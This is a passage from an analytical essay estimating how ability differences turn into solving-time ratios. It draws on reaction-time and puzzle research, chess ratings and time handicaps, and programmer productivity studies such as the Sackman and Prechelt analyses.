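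Researchers still disagree about the label. Löffler and colleagues (2024) studied executive functions, such as switching between tasks and ignoring distractions, and gave the opposite interpretation in their title, *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) found that a drift-rate factor from five tasks correlated with every other ability in the study. This is further evidence that drift rates matter, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because Weigard's group and Löffler's would both expect it.

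### Hard puzzles

Reaction-time tasks are so easy that almost everyone gets them right. Puzzles that people can fail give a closer comparison with the solving times of an hour and a week. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) analyzed data from 1,176 young adults who had taken both kinds of test. In the puzzles, they had to work out the hidden rule in each of 24 visual patterns, arranged from easy to hard, with no time limit.

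Schirner and colleagues found that people with higher general intelligence were faster on two simple tests of speed, as in other studies, but slower on the puzzles. The correlation between general intelligence and the typical time for a correct answer was 0.5. This was partly because the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so stronger solvers get further, meet harder puzzles and take longer on average. The researchers therefore compared the times on each puzzle separately. People with higher scores reached the correct answer sooner on the first eight puzzles and later on the remaining sixteen.

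Here, the abler people's lead on the puzzles they solved shrank and then reversed. This is hard to explain if abler people have either faster minds or better methods, because either advantage should have kept them ahead.

Lucky guesses could produce that reversal, even though Schirner and colleagues counted only correct answers, because a lucky guess counts as correct. Suppose a hard puzzle has five possible answers. Out of 100 low scorers, 10 work it out in a minute each, while the other 90 guess after ten seconds, and 18 of them guess right. The average time for the group's 28 correct answers is about 28 seconds. Out of 100 high scorers, 60 work it out in 40 seconds each, while the other 40 guess after ten seconds, and 8 of them guess right. Their average for a correct answer is about 36 seconds. The high scorers look slower, even though those who worked out the answer took only two-thirds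 as long as the low scorers who did. Hardly anyone needs to guess on easy puzzles, so the distortion disappears, and it would do so at about the point where the study's results change direction.

Persistence could also explain the result. Someone who keeps working and checks the answer takes longer and gets more puzzles right, so the extra time would be a cause of the high score. Schirner and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They used scans to build computer models of 650 participants' brains and simulated a decision in each. Models with more closely synchronized activity took longer to reach a decision and made fewer mistakes.

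The scans only weakly support this explanation. People whose brain regions were more active together took longer to answer correctly, but the correlation was just 0.13, and it held on easy puzzles as well as hard ones. The same measure had almost no correlation with general intelligence (0.02). The measure seems to reflect a person's usual pace more than their ability.

Wrong answers help distinguish persistence from luck, since lucky guesses produce only correct answers. In one model in *Faster ≠ Smarter*, the study of Czech schoolchildren, each extra unit of ability was associated with about 13 percent more time on wrong answers and no extra time on correct ones. So abler children persist longer before they fail. The study suggests that they may plan more, or see a hard puzzle as a challenge rather than a reason to stop. It also raises the possibility that persistence makes children abler.

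The lack of any link between ability and solving time on correct answers is harder to interpret. These puzzles also had only a few possible answers, so weaker children may have made quick lucky guesses that hid a real speed advantage among abler children. Persistence may have hidden some of that advantage too, if abler children spent the time they saved on checking their answers.

The children spent longest on puzzles that matched their ability. They averaged about 33 seconds when a puzzle's difficulty equalled their ability, 29 seconds when it was one unit above or below, and 25 seconds when it was two units above or below. Times on the college placement test in *A Psychometric Perspective on the Associations between Response Accuracy and Response* also peaked when difficulty matched ability.

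That analysis also gives a reason for caution when comparing two people on a single problem. A student with high general ability who never learned what the angles of a triangle add up to may struggle with a question that an average student answers at once. General ability usually explains less than half of the variation in who gets a particular question right. The rest includes luck and gaps in knowledge like this one. When one person solves a problem in an hour and another takes a week, the difference may be only that the first had seen the key idea before.

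More recent work also finds that the result depends on the kind of question. *Hierarchical Joint Modeling of Item Responses and Response Times* (2025), a preprint, covers 1,620 adults who took nine subtests of an online intelligence test. It uses van der Linden's model to estimate each person's pace after allowing for how much time each question needs. The correlation between pace and ability ranged from −0.21 to 0.14 on verbal questions and from −0.77 to −0.47 on visual and spatial ones, where abler people worked more slowly. The preprint concludes that pace is independent of ability, which fits the verbal results but is hard to reconcile with a correlation of −0.77.

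### Whether speed causes ability

The modest link between reaction time and ability might exist only because intelligence tests are timed. Der and Deary gave people ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each.

In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023) measured how much a reasoning test's time limit affects its correlation with reaction time. They gave 200 young adults four sets of puzzles about shapes, with three or four minutes for each set. The participants also did a reaction-time task in which a plus sign appeared in a single box, or in one of two or four boxes. Their average reaction times were 263, 321 and 402 milliseconds, respectively. People who run out of time leave the last questions blank, so the researchers estimated the effect of the time limit from how unanswered questions increased toward the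 end of each set. When they removed this effect statistically, the correlation between reaction time and reasoning went from −0.42 to −0.32, and the shared variance fell from 18 percent to 10 percent.

The link therefore remains without the time limit, but it is weaker. Two earlier comparisons that Borter and colleagues review differ on how much weaker. In one, half the participants took timed intelligence tests and half took untimed ones, and the correlation with speed was about the same in both halves. In the other, 367 people took both timed and untimed reasoning tests, and speed was more closely related to scores on the timed ones.

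Borter and colleagues then split reaction time into two parts. One part stayed the same however many boxes there were, and probably reflects seeing, pressing and alertness. The other was the extra time needed as the number of boxes grew. The constant part had almost no correlation with reasoning (−0.07) once they had removed the effect of the time limit, while the part that grew correlated at −0.48. The constant part did predict who would run short of time, so being quick at the simplest steps helped people reach more questions, but it had little to do with whether they could reason out the answers. The participants were mostly university students, with an average IQ of 110. The researchers caution that tiredness and learning during the test may have affected their estimate of the time limit's effect.

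A correlation between speed and ability can't show whether one causes the other or something else causes both. A better test is to make people faster and see whether they become more intelligent. Training doesn't seem to make people faster in general. Schirner and colleagues cite evidence that people who practise speeded tasks get faster at those tasks but not at others.

In *Evidence for positive allosteric modulation of cognitive-enhancing effects of nicotine*, nicotine made healthy volunteers react faster on an attention task and miss fewer targets. Schubert and Frischkorn describe an experiment in which nicotine increased mental speed but did not raise intelligence. They take this as evidence against the simple account that faster nerves produce higher ability by letting the brain gather information faster.

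Nicotine is a poor test of that chain, however, because the expected effect is tiny. Suppose a drug shortens four-choice reactions by 10 milliseconds, and the whole correlation Der and Deary found at age 30 arises because speed causes ability. The drug should then raise scores by 10/72 × 0.44, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is less than one IQ point. A small experiment would miss it. Nicotine's effect also varies from person to person. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* describes a trial in which nicotine had no overall effect on people aged 18 to 30. Within each age group, it helped those who performed worst without it and impaired those who performed best.

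Some evidence favours a causal role for speed. Schubert and Frischkorn cite studies that followed children and adolescents over several years. Changes in white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, came first, followed by changes in processing speed, then working memory, then reasoning. This order is consistent with speed helping reasoning to develop, although an earlier change does not necessarily cause a later one.

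Differences between age groups also hint that quickness affects scores. The 69-year-olds in Der and Deary's study took 190 milliseconds longer on the four-choice task than the 30-year-olds, or 2.6 standard deviations. Among the 30-year-olds, each standard deviation of slowness went with a score 0.44 standard deviations lower. If slowness lowers scores at that rate, the 69-year-olds should have scored 2.6 × 0.44, or about 1.2, standard deviations below the 30-year-olds. They scored 1.1 below. For the 50-year-olds, the predicted difference was 0.5 and the actual difference was 0.3. But the groups were born about twenty years apart and had different schooling, and the test's ten-minute limit penalized the slower groups directly.

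Speed and ability could also both depend on how well the brain's regions are connected, which is the explanation Schubert and Frischkorn prefer. Messaritaki, Hedge and colleagues (2026), in *Composite reaction time and variability correlate with whole-brain white-matter characteristics*, tested whether these connections are related to speed in 159 adults, using an unusually powerful scanner. They announced their analysis in advance, which prevents researchers from picking out favourable results afterwards. People with more efficient white-matter networks did react faster, but the association was small (−0.18, on a scale like that of a correlation), and age accounted for much of it. Drift rates showed no association with the networks. If good connections make people both quick and intelligent, the effect on quickness is barely detectable with present scanners.

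### Which pattern the results fit

The laboratory results come closer to the missing-capacity account of ability than to the faster-mind or better-steps accounts, though they also show a small difference in speed. On the easiest tasks, people one standard deviation higher in ability take 6 to 10 percent less time. On harder puzzles, abler people's time advantage shrinks or reverses, but they are more likely to find the answer.

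The fit is only partial, because in the simplified model of a missing capacity, solving times also rise steeply just above a person's limit, from about an hour to a week. The children's puzzles showed no such rise. A child working at her limit took only about 1.3 times as long as a child for whom the same puzzle was two units too easy. Children at their limit could give an answer and move on whenever they liked, and many of those answers were wrong, so their recorded times are often the times at which they stopped trying. An experimenter would need problems that nobody can guess and solvers with a reason to keep going to see a steep rise.

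The puzzles were also short. In the search example, a modest difference in judgment produced a ratio of 2.5 when a solution took five correct choices in a row, and 38 when it took twenty. A puzzle that takes half a minute probably involves only a few such choices, and quick guesses by weak solvers and careful checking by strong ones could easily hide a ratio of two or three there. Ratios of 38 or more, if they occur, would show up only in problems that take people hours or days, and none of these experiments used one.

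## Games in which thinking time can be traded for skill

Unlike those experiments, chess has problems that can occupy a strong player for half an hour and time limits that organizers can choose. It also has a common scale of skill. Nobody can time a solution directly, because nothing tells a player when they have found the best move. But we can compare how well people play with more or less time, and then estimate how much more time a weaker player would need to match a stronger one.

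### What a rating gap means

Chess players have Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. A player's expected score *E* against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, depends only on the gap between their ratings:

*E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))*

A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 percent, one rated 200 points above should score 76 percent, and one rated 400 points above should score 91 percent, or odds of 10 to 1. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master at the University at Buffalo, studies the quality of players' moves. His *Time and Difficulty* (2024) puts a bright beginner at about 1000, a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200 and a contender for the world championship at 2800.

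A rating measures a player only against others in the same group. In *Interview with Kenneth Regan, esteemed chess statistician* (Krunic, 2024), Regan illustrates this with American football. One set of ratings gave the Buffalo Bills 1658, which doesn't mean that they play football as well as a club player plays chess. But when they met a team rated 260 points lower, their chances were about 82 percent by the formula, the same as those of a chess player with a 260-point lead.

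Converting a gap in Elo ratings into a ratio of thinking times requires knowing how many rating points a player gains from a given amount of extra time. Elo ratings, like IQ scores, do not give ratios of ability, and a player favored at odds of 10 to 1 does not necessarily think ten times as fast.

### Points gained from extra time

Regan estimates this number by using strong chess programs to judge the quality of each move, then finding the rating at which players normally choose moves of that quality. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, compares three common time limits. A standard game allows each player 150 minutes for the first 60 moves, a typical rapid game 25 minutes and a typical blitz game 5. Play is about 240 points worse in rapid games than in standard ones and about 575 points worse in blitz, each with a margin of error of about 25 points.

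Going from 25 minutes to 150 is 2.6 doublings and gains about 93 points per doubling. Going from 5 minutes to 25 is 2.3 doublings and gains 335 points, or about 144 per doubling.

For still shorter games, there is a natural experiment on the chess site Lichess, where tournament players may choose to give up half their time before a game starts. The blog post *Fair time handicaps* uses tens of thousands of games in which only the stronger player did so, and works out from the results how many rating points the choice cost. The two sources together give this picture:

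| Change in one player's time for the game | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds to 1 minute | 293 |
| 1½ to 3 minutes | 168 |
| 2½ to 5 minutes | 155 |
| 5 to 25 minutes | 144 |
| 25 to 150 minutes | 93 |

The top rows are less reliable as measures of thought, because players in a one-minute game spend much of their time moving the pieces. Players who give up half their time may also be the ones who take the game lightly, which would exaggerate the points lost by halving the time. Regan's figures have also changed. His blog post *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) put the loss at the World Rapid Championships at 280 to 290 points, which would make each doubling worth about 110 points. With either figure, a doubling is still worth less in a long game than in a short one.

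Comparing quick and slow moves within the same games gives a misleading estimate of the value of thinking time, because people move quickly when the right move is obvious and think for a long time mostly when the position is hard. Regan made this comparison for players rated 2000 to 2200 at a tournament for seniors. They played at a level of 3235, far above any human champion, on moves that took them ten seconds or less, and at a level of 1235 on moves that took 10 to 15 minutes. Children under eight showed the same pattern.

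### Turning points into hours

If every doubling of time bought 60 points, a gap of 600 points would take ten doublings to close, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The weaker player would need about a thousand times as long. In general,

*time ratio = 2^(rating gap / points per doubling)*

A modest error in the gain per doubling of thinking time changes the answer greatly, because the gain is in the exponent. At 93 points per doubling, closing the same 600-point gap takes 6.5 doublings, or about 87 times as long. At 40 points, it takes 15 doublings, or nearly 33,000 times as long.

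A gap of 600 points separates a master from a contender for the world title. If each doubling of thinking time adds a constant 93 points, the master would need about nine days of continuous thought to play as well as the contender plays in 150 minutes. A week is 168 times as long as an hour, which corresponds to a gap of about 690 points. The ratio of 40 between a working week and an hour corresponds to about 490. By this estimate, chess regularly produces time ratios as large as that between a week and an hour, though between players of clearly unequal skill.

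The calculation assumes that the 145th hour of thought is as useful as the table's last row suggests, but the table gives reason to doubt this. Between its last two rows, the gain falls by about 16 percent with each doubling. If it kept falling at that rate, the first doubling beyond 150 minutes would add about 67 points, the next 56, and all further doublings would bring the total to about 400. The master would then approach 2600 and never reach 2800, even with unlimited time. The same two measurements are consistent with both this result and the estimate of nine days. Only games in which the weaker player has many times the normal allowance could show which is right.

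### Slow masters and hurried champions

*Fair time handicaps* includes a small test of the conversion. Its author and four friends, with ratings from 1969 to 2217, each played the others twice, with less time for the stronger player. In the most lopsided pairing, the stronger player started with about one minute and the weaker with four, and both received two extra seconds per move. The rating formula predicts that the stronger players would have scored about 13.6 points out of 20 without a handicap. With it, they scored 10.5, just over half. Twenty games are too few to show much, as its author acknowledges. The handicap also worked by hurrying the stronger players, so the test shows that a strong player short of time can play like a weaker one, but not that a weak player with plenty of time can play like a strong one.

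The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who in the 1940s asked players of different strengths to think aloud about positions, made a much more extreme comparison. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* reports his remark that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, a ratio of at least 180. This is a judgment about understanding, not a measured solving time, but it suggests that the amateur was not just thinking the champion's thoughts more slowly. De Groot found that world-class players turned to promising moves much sooner than weaker experts, without considering many more moves.

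If chess champions rely on seeing the right moves at once, having less time should weaken their play only a little. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon tested this in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), using results from Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Kasparov had played matches against national teams, facing four to eight opponents at once, many of them grandmasters, so he had much less time for each move. Gobet and Simon concluded that he played only slightly below his usual level. Gobet later added four more matches to the data and reported a median performance rating of 2682, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points.

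That is about 120 points below the 2800 that Regan assigns to championship play. If Kasparov faced six opponents and gave each game a sixth of the normal time, Regan's figures would predict a loss of about 240 points. Kasparov seems to have lost about half as much, although the comparison is rough because his rating varied over the years and his results varied widely between matches.

An individual player may not show the usual drop in quality in faster games. When Magnus Carlsen kept his world title by winning three rapid games in 2018, Regan estimated the quality of his moves at 2945, above his rating in slow chess, with a margin of error of 190. Regan's estimate for his opponent, Fabiano Caruana, was 2575, a typical drop from slow chess. A reader suggested that Carlsen's figure was high because Caruana was short of time, and Regan agreed that one-sided games often inflate the winner's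 statistics.

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst studied a larger group in 2003. They used a computer to find blunders in games between leading grandmasters, generally counting moves at least one and a half pawns worse than the best available. In slow games, with about three minutes a move, the players made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves. In rapid games at a series of tournaments in Monaco, with less than 30 seconds a move, they made 6.85. They made 7.63 when they played at about the same speed without seeing the board. Chabris and Hearst called the increase in blunders with faster play substantial and took it as evidence that looking ahead matters a great deal.

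Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same counts. The players had lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time, yet made only 36.5 percent more blunders, or about two more in every thousand moves. He argued that if their skill consisted mainly of searching through possible continuations, such a large cut should have increased blunders far more. He conceded that judging whether 36.5 percent was a lot would require knowing how often weaker players blunder.

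Regan found a drop of 200 to 210 rating points in the rapid games in Monaco. That is enough to turn an even match into one where the side with more time scores about 76 percent. But it is far smaller than the gap between grandmasters and ordinary club players, who would still lose badly to a hurried grandmaster. Chabris and Hearst were therefore right that time matters, though most of a grandmaster's advantage survives when time is short, as Gobet argued.

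### Whether time widens the gap

Another way to separate fast and slow thinking is to see whether the same people win at both speeds. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, examined three sets of tournaments with five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the normal time. Players' results in these tournaments accounted for up to 81 percent of the variance in their ratings, a correlation of up to 0.9.

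This correlation shows that players rank in much the same order when they have little time to look ahead. It doesn't measure how much worse everyone plays, since it would be perfect if every player lost exactly 575 points in blitz. It also doesn't prove that recognition produces most of the skill in slow games, because people who have spent years learning to recognize good moves have usually learned to calculate as well.

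The size of the gap between players is more informative. If one player simply thinks twice as fast as another, her lead should shrink as games get longer. She is always one doubling of time ahead, and a doubling is worth about 144 points between 5 and 25 minutes but only 93 between 25 and 150. In the search model, a player whose better judgment leaves her fewer options to consider should instead see her lead grow, if extra depth is worth about the same to both players. Each doubling of time lets a player who sees three options worth considering at each point look 0.63 choices deeper, while one who sees an average of 2.5 can look 0.76 choices deeper.

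*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), by Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues, found that differences in skill predicted results less well when players had less time. This was true both for players of various strengths on an online server and for world championship matches. The researchers concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

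Burns also found that less time narrows the differences between players, but that this effect is smaller among stronger players, which fits the idea that experts depend more on recognition. The two studies therefore agree that a longer game favours the better player but disagree about who relies most on slow thought. Neither study rules out that the gap may narrow simply because chance decides more games when even good players, short of time, make random slips or run out the clock. A player with better judgment would then win less often in blitz than in longer games, even if the advantage in judgment were just as large.

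### Recognition learned over years

If experts recognize good moves quickly, they must first have learned what to recognize. Gobet's computer model of this process, SEARCH, stores familiar groups of pieces and larger patterns and uses them to suggest moves. In a version with 150,000 stored groups, roughly a grandmaster's knowledge, 85 percent of the moves considered come from these memories and 15 percent from general rules of thumb. The memories let the model look further ahead by suggesting what to examine next, and they often make looking ahead unnecessary by immediately identifying a position as good or bad.

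Sigman et al. (2010) also reject the idea that chess skill is just speed, and cite earlier findings that experts search deeper than weaker players but not more widely. In the formula *T = N / v*, experts have a smaller *N* because they avoid most of the work.

Laboratory tests of quickness support the same view. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and processing speed, which means that processing speed explains about 6 percent of the variance in skill. The correlation with reasoning was also 0.24, and fell to 0.11 among adults. Studies of serious players probably understate both correlations, since people who are bad at chess tend to give it up. Even so, the correlations are low enough that practice could explain much of the variation in skill.

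Comparing times at the board leaves out the many thousands of hours of earlier study behind the champion's five seconds of thought. An amateur with fifteen minutes, or even a week, has to calculate what the champion has already learned. Similarly, if one person solves a problem faster than another after spending years on related ones, their total times may differ much less than their solving times, or the faster solver may have spent more time in total.

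Experimenters can measure this trade in game-playing programs because they control both the training and the thinking time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones studied programs that taught themselves Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He used boards from three to nine cells across and varied how much computation each program used for training and for searching during play. A program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search.

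At that rate, a program needs about 78 times as much training as another to play as well after an hour's search as the other does after a week's on identical hardware. A very large time ratio can therefore arise with no difference in speed, but it requires a large difference in training. The trade has a limit, because a program that already plays well with hardly any search has little search time left to cut. Small boards and a single game are also a narrow basis for predictions about other kinds of problem.

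### Play above the human range

Chess programs passed the best humans long ago. Regan lists Stockfish 16 at 3544, which is 744 points above the championship level of 2800. By the Elo formula, a player at 2800 would score about 1.4 points in a hundred games against it. But programs earn such ratings mainly against other programs, so Regan's warning about separate groups applies, and the true gap could be larger or smaller.

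If the gap is right, the thinking time needed again depends heavily on the gain assumed per doubling. At 93 points per doubling, the human would need about 260 times the normal allowance, or 27 days of continuous thought for each game. At 60 points, it would be a year and a half. If the gains continued to fall by 16 percent with each doubling, no amount of time would be enough. Even when ratings show that a machine plays far better than any human, they may not be enough to work out how much human thinking time its advantage is worth.

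A head start in material is easier to picture than a head start in time. Regan finds that when two players are both rated 2000, the one ahead by 1.3 pawns can expect to score 75 percent, the same as a player rated about 190 points above the opponent. At that rate, 744 points would be worth about five pawns, the usual value of a rook. But better players make fewer of the mistakes that let an opponent recover, so a world champion would probably need a smaller head start than that to score evenly against a program.

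The programs are also relevant to a common argument that advantages above the human level will be small because the work of searching grows too steeply with depth. With an average of 2.5 options worth considering at each point, a machine that examined a million times as many continuations as a person would see only about 15 choices further ahead. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that chess and Go are hard in this same way, yet machines beat the best humans at both. A program can win at chess without solving it, because it only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent, and in a close game a few extra moves of foresight can decide the result.

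That reply works best for contests, where a slightly better choice can win the game, so a small difference in how far ahead the players see can produce a lopsided score. On a problem with a fixed answer, one solver may see 15 choices further than another, but both fail if the answer lies 20 choices beyond the weaker solver's reach. If the answer is within easy reach of both, they may take about the same time. Lopsided scores in chess therefore do not imply equally lopsided solving times elsewhere.

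Chess also has a ceiling, because a player can do no better than avoid mistakes, and careful play often ends in a draw. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, chess program testers discuss why programs draw more often when both get more time. One contributor argues that the programs are plainly stronger with an hour than with a second, and that this exposes a flaw in the Elo model.

A shrinking return on extra time may mean that thought is becoming less useful, or that the game leaves little room for better play to raise the score. Suppose one program plays 100 games against another, winning 60, losing 20 and drawing 20. It scores 70 percent, which corresponds to a rating lead of 147 points. With more time, it wins 20, loses 5 and draws 75. Its score drops to 57.5 percent and its lead to 52 points, even though it now wins four games for every loss instead of three.

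People can exploit that ceiling against a far stronger opponent. A reader's comment on *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* describes a 2018 exhibition game in which four humans, led by a grandmaster, drew with AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess. They had expected its favourite opening, and they traded pieces as fast as they could from the first move, until too few remained for its greater skill to matter.

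## Differences in speed and output at work

Researchers can record hours and output at work directly, whereas chess ratings give time ratios only after an uncertain conversion. The psychologist David Wechsler reported in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) that the best and worst of a thousand people differ by a factor of about two to three on many measured abilities. William Shockley compared scientists' output in 1957 and found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. Both results can be right if research draws on several abilities whose effects multiply.

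### Wechsler's narrow range

The reaction times that Der and Deary measured agree with Wechsler's figure. On a bell curve, the best and worst of a thousand people are typically about 6.5 standard deviations apart. Among the 30-year-olds on the four-choice task, the fastest of a thousand would therefore take about 305 milliseconds and the slowest about 773, or about 2.5 times as long.

But the ratio depends on the task. AI Impacts notes that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. The ratio also depends on the measure, because in the diffusion model the ratio between two people's times at equal accuracy is the square of the ratio between their drift rates.

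Wechsler's method also requires a scale with a true zero and a task that everyone can do to some degree, which excludes most hard problems. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, so the ratio between best and worst is undefined. Training can also widen the range: most people can repeat only four or five digits in reverse order, but memory performers have trained themselves to recall hundreds. Wechsler's figure is therefore most believable for single, simple abilities that people haven't specially practised.

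### Shockley's eight hurdles

Shockley proposed that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on an ecology blog, lists them: thinking of a good problem, being able to work on it, recognizing a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper to a journal, and persisting in making changes. If each hurdle has its own chance of success, the publication rate is proportional to the product of the eight chances. Someone who is 50 percent better than average at every hurdle would then publish about 26 times as much as average (1.5⁸).

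We can test this with the narrow range that Wechsler reported. Suppose the best and worst of a thousand researchers differ by a factor of 2.5 at each hurdle, and that skill at one hurdle is unrelated to skill at the others. Suppose also that skill at each hurdle is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Few people are then good or bad at all eight hurdles, so the spread of the product, measured in logarithms, is only √8, or about 2.8, times the spread at one hurdle. The best and worst of the thousand therefore differ in output by a factor of 2.5 to the power 2.8, or about 13, which is close to Shockley's "at least ten times" even though nobody has to be extraordinary at any one hurdle.

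The factor of 26 is much harder to reach. Under the same assumptions, someone 50 percent better than average at all eight hurdles would be about eight standard deviations above the average in output, too rare to expect even once among everyone who has ever lived. If the correlation between any two skills were 0.3, about one researcher in 500,000 would reach it, and the gap between the best and worst of a thousand researchers would grow to a factor of about 96. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how closely the skills are related, which can't be determined from a count of papers.

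The model also has a ceiling, because no chance of success can exceed 100 percent. A researcher can be 50 percent better than average at a hurdle only if the average researcher clears it at most two times in three. If the average researcher clears every hurdle exactly two times in three, they turn about 4 percent of ideas into papers, and one who is 50 percent better at each hurdle turns all of them into papers. More ability at these hurdles could not raise that rate, although a quicker researcher could start more projects.

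Other processes would produce the same skewed output. Readers of the blog post point to cumulative advantage, in which early success brings money, assistants and collaborators, which then help produce the next success. Since those gains also multiply, the shape of the distribution can't show how much of the output came from the researcher's abilities. Collaboration also changes the calculation, because someone who writes badly can work with someone who writes well.

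The low end of Shockley's scale also makes ratios of output unreliable. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968), a follow-up to Shockley's work, gives a typical distribution of papers over four years. More than a third of the staff had published nothing, and a very small fraction had produced most of the papers. The ratio of the top researcher's output to a colleague's is undefined if the colleague published nothing, and if the colleague published one paper, a second would halve the ratio.

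A researcher's rate of publication also doesn't measure how fast they solve problems. Most of the eight hurdles come after the researcher has a result, and two of them are largely about dealing with journals. The hurdle closest to solving a given problem is the ability to work on it, and someone 50 percent better at that alone would take two-thirds of the time. One reader objects that this hurdle contains more steps than the others, so differences might compound within it. To test this, researchers need to give many people the same problem and time them.

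### Twelve programmers and a famous ratio

Programming comes closest to such a test. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) was designed to compare two ways of using a computer. Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs, one that evaluated algebraic equations and one that found the only path through a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Each person debugged one program at a terminal that responded immediately, and the other by handing in each test run and waiting two hours for the result. Timing stopped only when the program processed a standard set of inputs without errors.

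The differences between people were more striking than those between the two ways of working. The slowest programmer needed 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. The ratio was 26 to 1 for debugging the maze program, 16 to 1 for writing the algebra program, and 25 to 1 for writing the maze program.

The figure of 28 became famous, and it is misleading. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, went back to the raw data, building on a correction that had appeared in 1981. The published ratio compares people who had worked under different conditions, including the two-hour waits, which counted as working time. Within a single condition, the largest ratio was 14. Three of the twelve had also used assembly language, which spells out a program in the machine's own elementary instructions, while the others used a higher-level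 language. Two of those three were the slowest of all. Without them, the largest ratio was 9.5. (Prechelt's text attaches the 28 to the maze program, but his table and the original paper both give it for the algebra program.)

His more basic objection to comparing the best person with the worst was that the ratio grows with the number of people tested. He preferred to split a group into a slower and a faster half and divide the slower half's median time by the faster half's. He then collected 1,491 work times from 614 people on 61 tasks, which included writing, testing, reviewing and modifying programs.

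| Comparison | The 1960s experiment | The larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest person to fastest | 12.5 to 14 | Rarely above 10, except in writing programs |
| Slowest quarter to fastest quarter | 4.2 to 8 | Typically 2 to 3 |
| Slower half to faster half | 2.4 to 7.2 | Usually below 2, except in writing programs |

Individuals can differ by much more than the ratio of 2 between the slower and faster halves. If working times are lognormal, that ratio implies that the slowest of twelve people takes about 5 times as long as the fastest, and the slowest of a thousand about 28 times as long. Two people whose times differ by a factor of 168 would be about ten standard deviations apart, for instance if each were a one-in-several-million case, one slow and one fast. This calculation extrapolates far beyond Prechelt's groups, none of which had more than 38 people, and real times may have a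 longer tail.

A later dataset shows similar results. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) describes a comparison in which Prechelt had people write the same program in seven languages. Among those who used Java, the times ranged from 3.8 to 63 hours, a ratio of 17. But the 75th-percentile time was only 2.55 times the 25th-percentile time.

Prechelt also checked whether longer tasks produce larger ratios, as they should if a weaker solver wastes effort at every stage. They did not, and if anything the ratios were smaller for longer tasks. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a modest advantage in judgment normally grows into a huge one as problems get longer. However, his tasks took from a few minutes to a few dozen hours, and a long task may consist of many easy parts. In most of the experiments, some people also finished early by handing in worse work, so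 comparing times alone could hide part of the true gap. The times of code reviewers, who can stop whenever they like, differed least, probably because the differences between them showed up as missed defects.

Some of the variation comes from the task, the day, and the workplace rather than from lasting differences between people. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) cites a small study in which one developer's time to fix defects varied widely from task to task. Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball* summarizes a study from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that attributed much of the apparent gap to a few very poor performers and to large day-to-day swings in the same person's productivity. If half of the variance in log times came from such swings, the lasting difference between the slower and faster halves would shrink from a factor of 2 to about 1.6. According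 to *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister claimed that organizations vary in performance almost as much as individuals do.

### Knowing the code

In 2025, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared how long different people took to resolve the same software issues. Outside contractors took several times as long as the maintainers, who looked after the project's code. This gap is larger than the one between the slower and faster halves in most of Prechelt's groups. The obvious difference between the contractors and the maintainers is familiarity with the project. A contractor has to find out how the program is organized, which file contains the fault and what else a change might break, most of which a maintainer learned months or years earlier.

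METR did not match the two groups on intelligence, so the comparison can't exclude a difference in general ability. But contractors who stayed with the project would eventually know it as well as the maintainers do, and maintainers who moved to another project would have to learn unfamiliar code. If the maintainers' advantage came mainly from general ability, they should keep most of it on a new project. Having each group work on the other's code would show how much they keep. The choice of comparison group also affects AI time horizons, which measure the length of a task by how long it takes skilled humans.

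Differences in knowledge probably inflated the 1968 results too. Only eight of the twelve programmers already knew the recommended language, and one learned it to take part. Sackman and colleagues also gave people a written test of basic programming knowledge. Trainees' scores correlated with their class grades, but experienced programmers' scores had no detectable correlation with their performance. They suggested that general programming skill explains much of the difference between beginners, and that separate, specialized skills replace it as people gain experience. With only twelve programmers, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be unlikely to occur by chance, so the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

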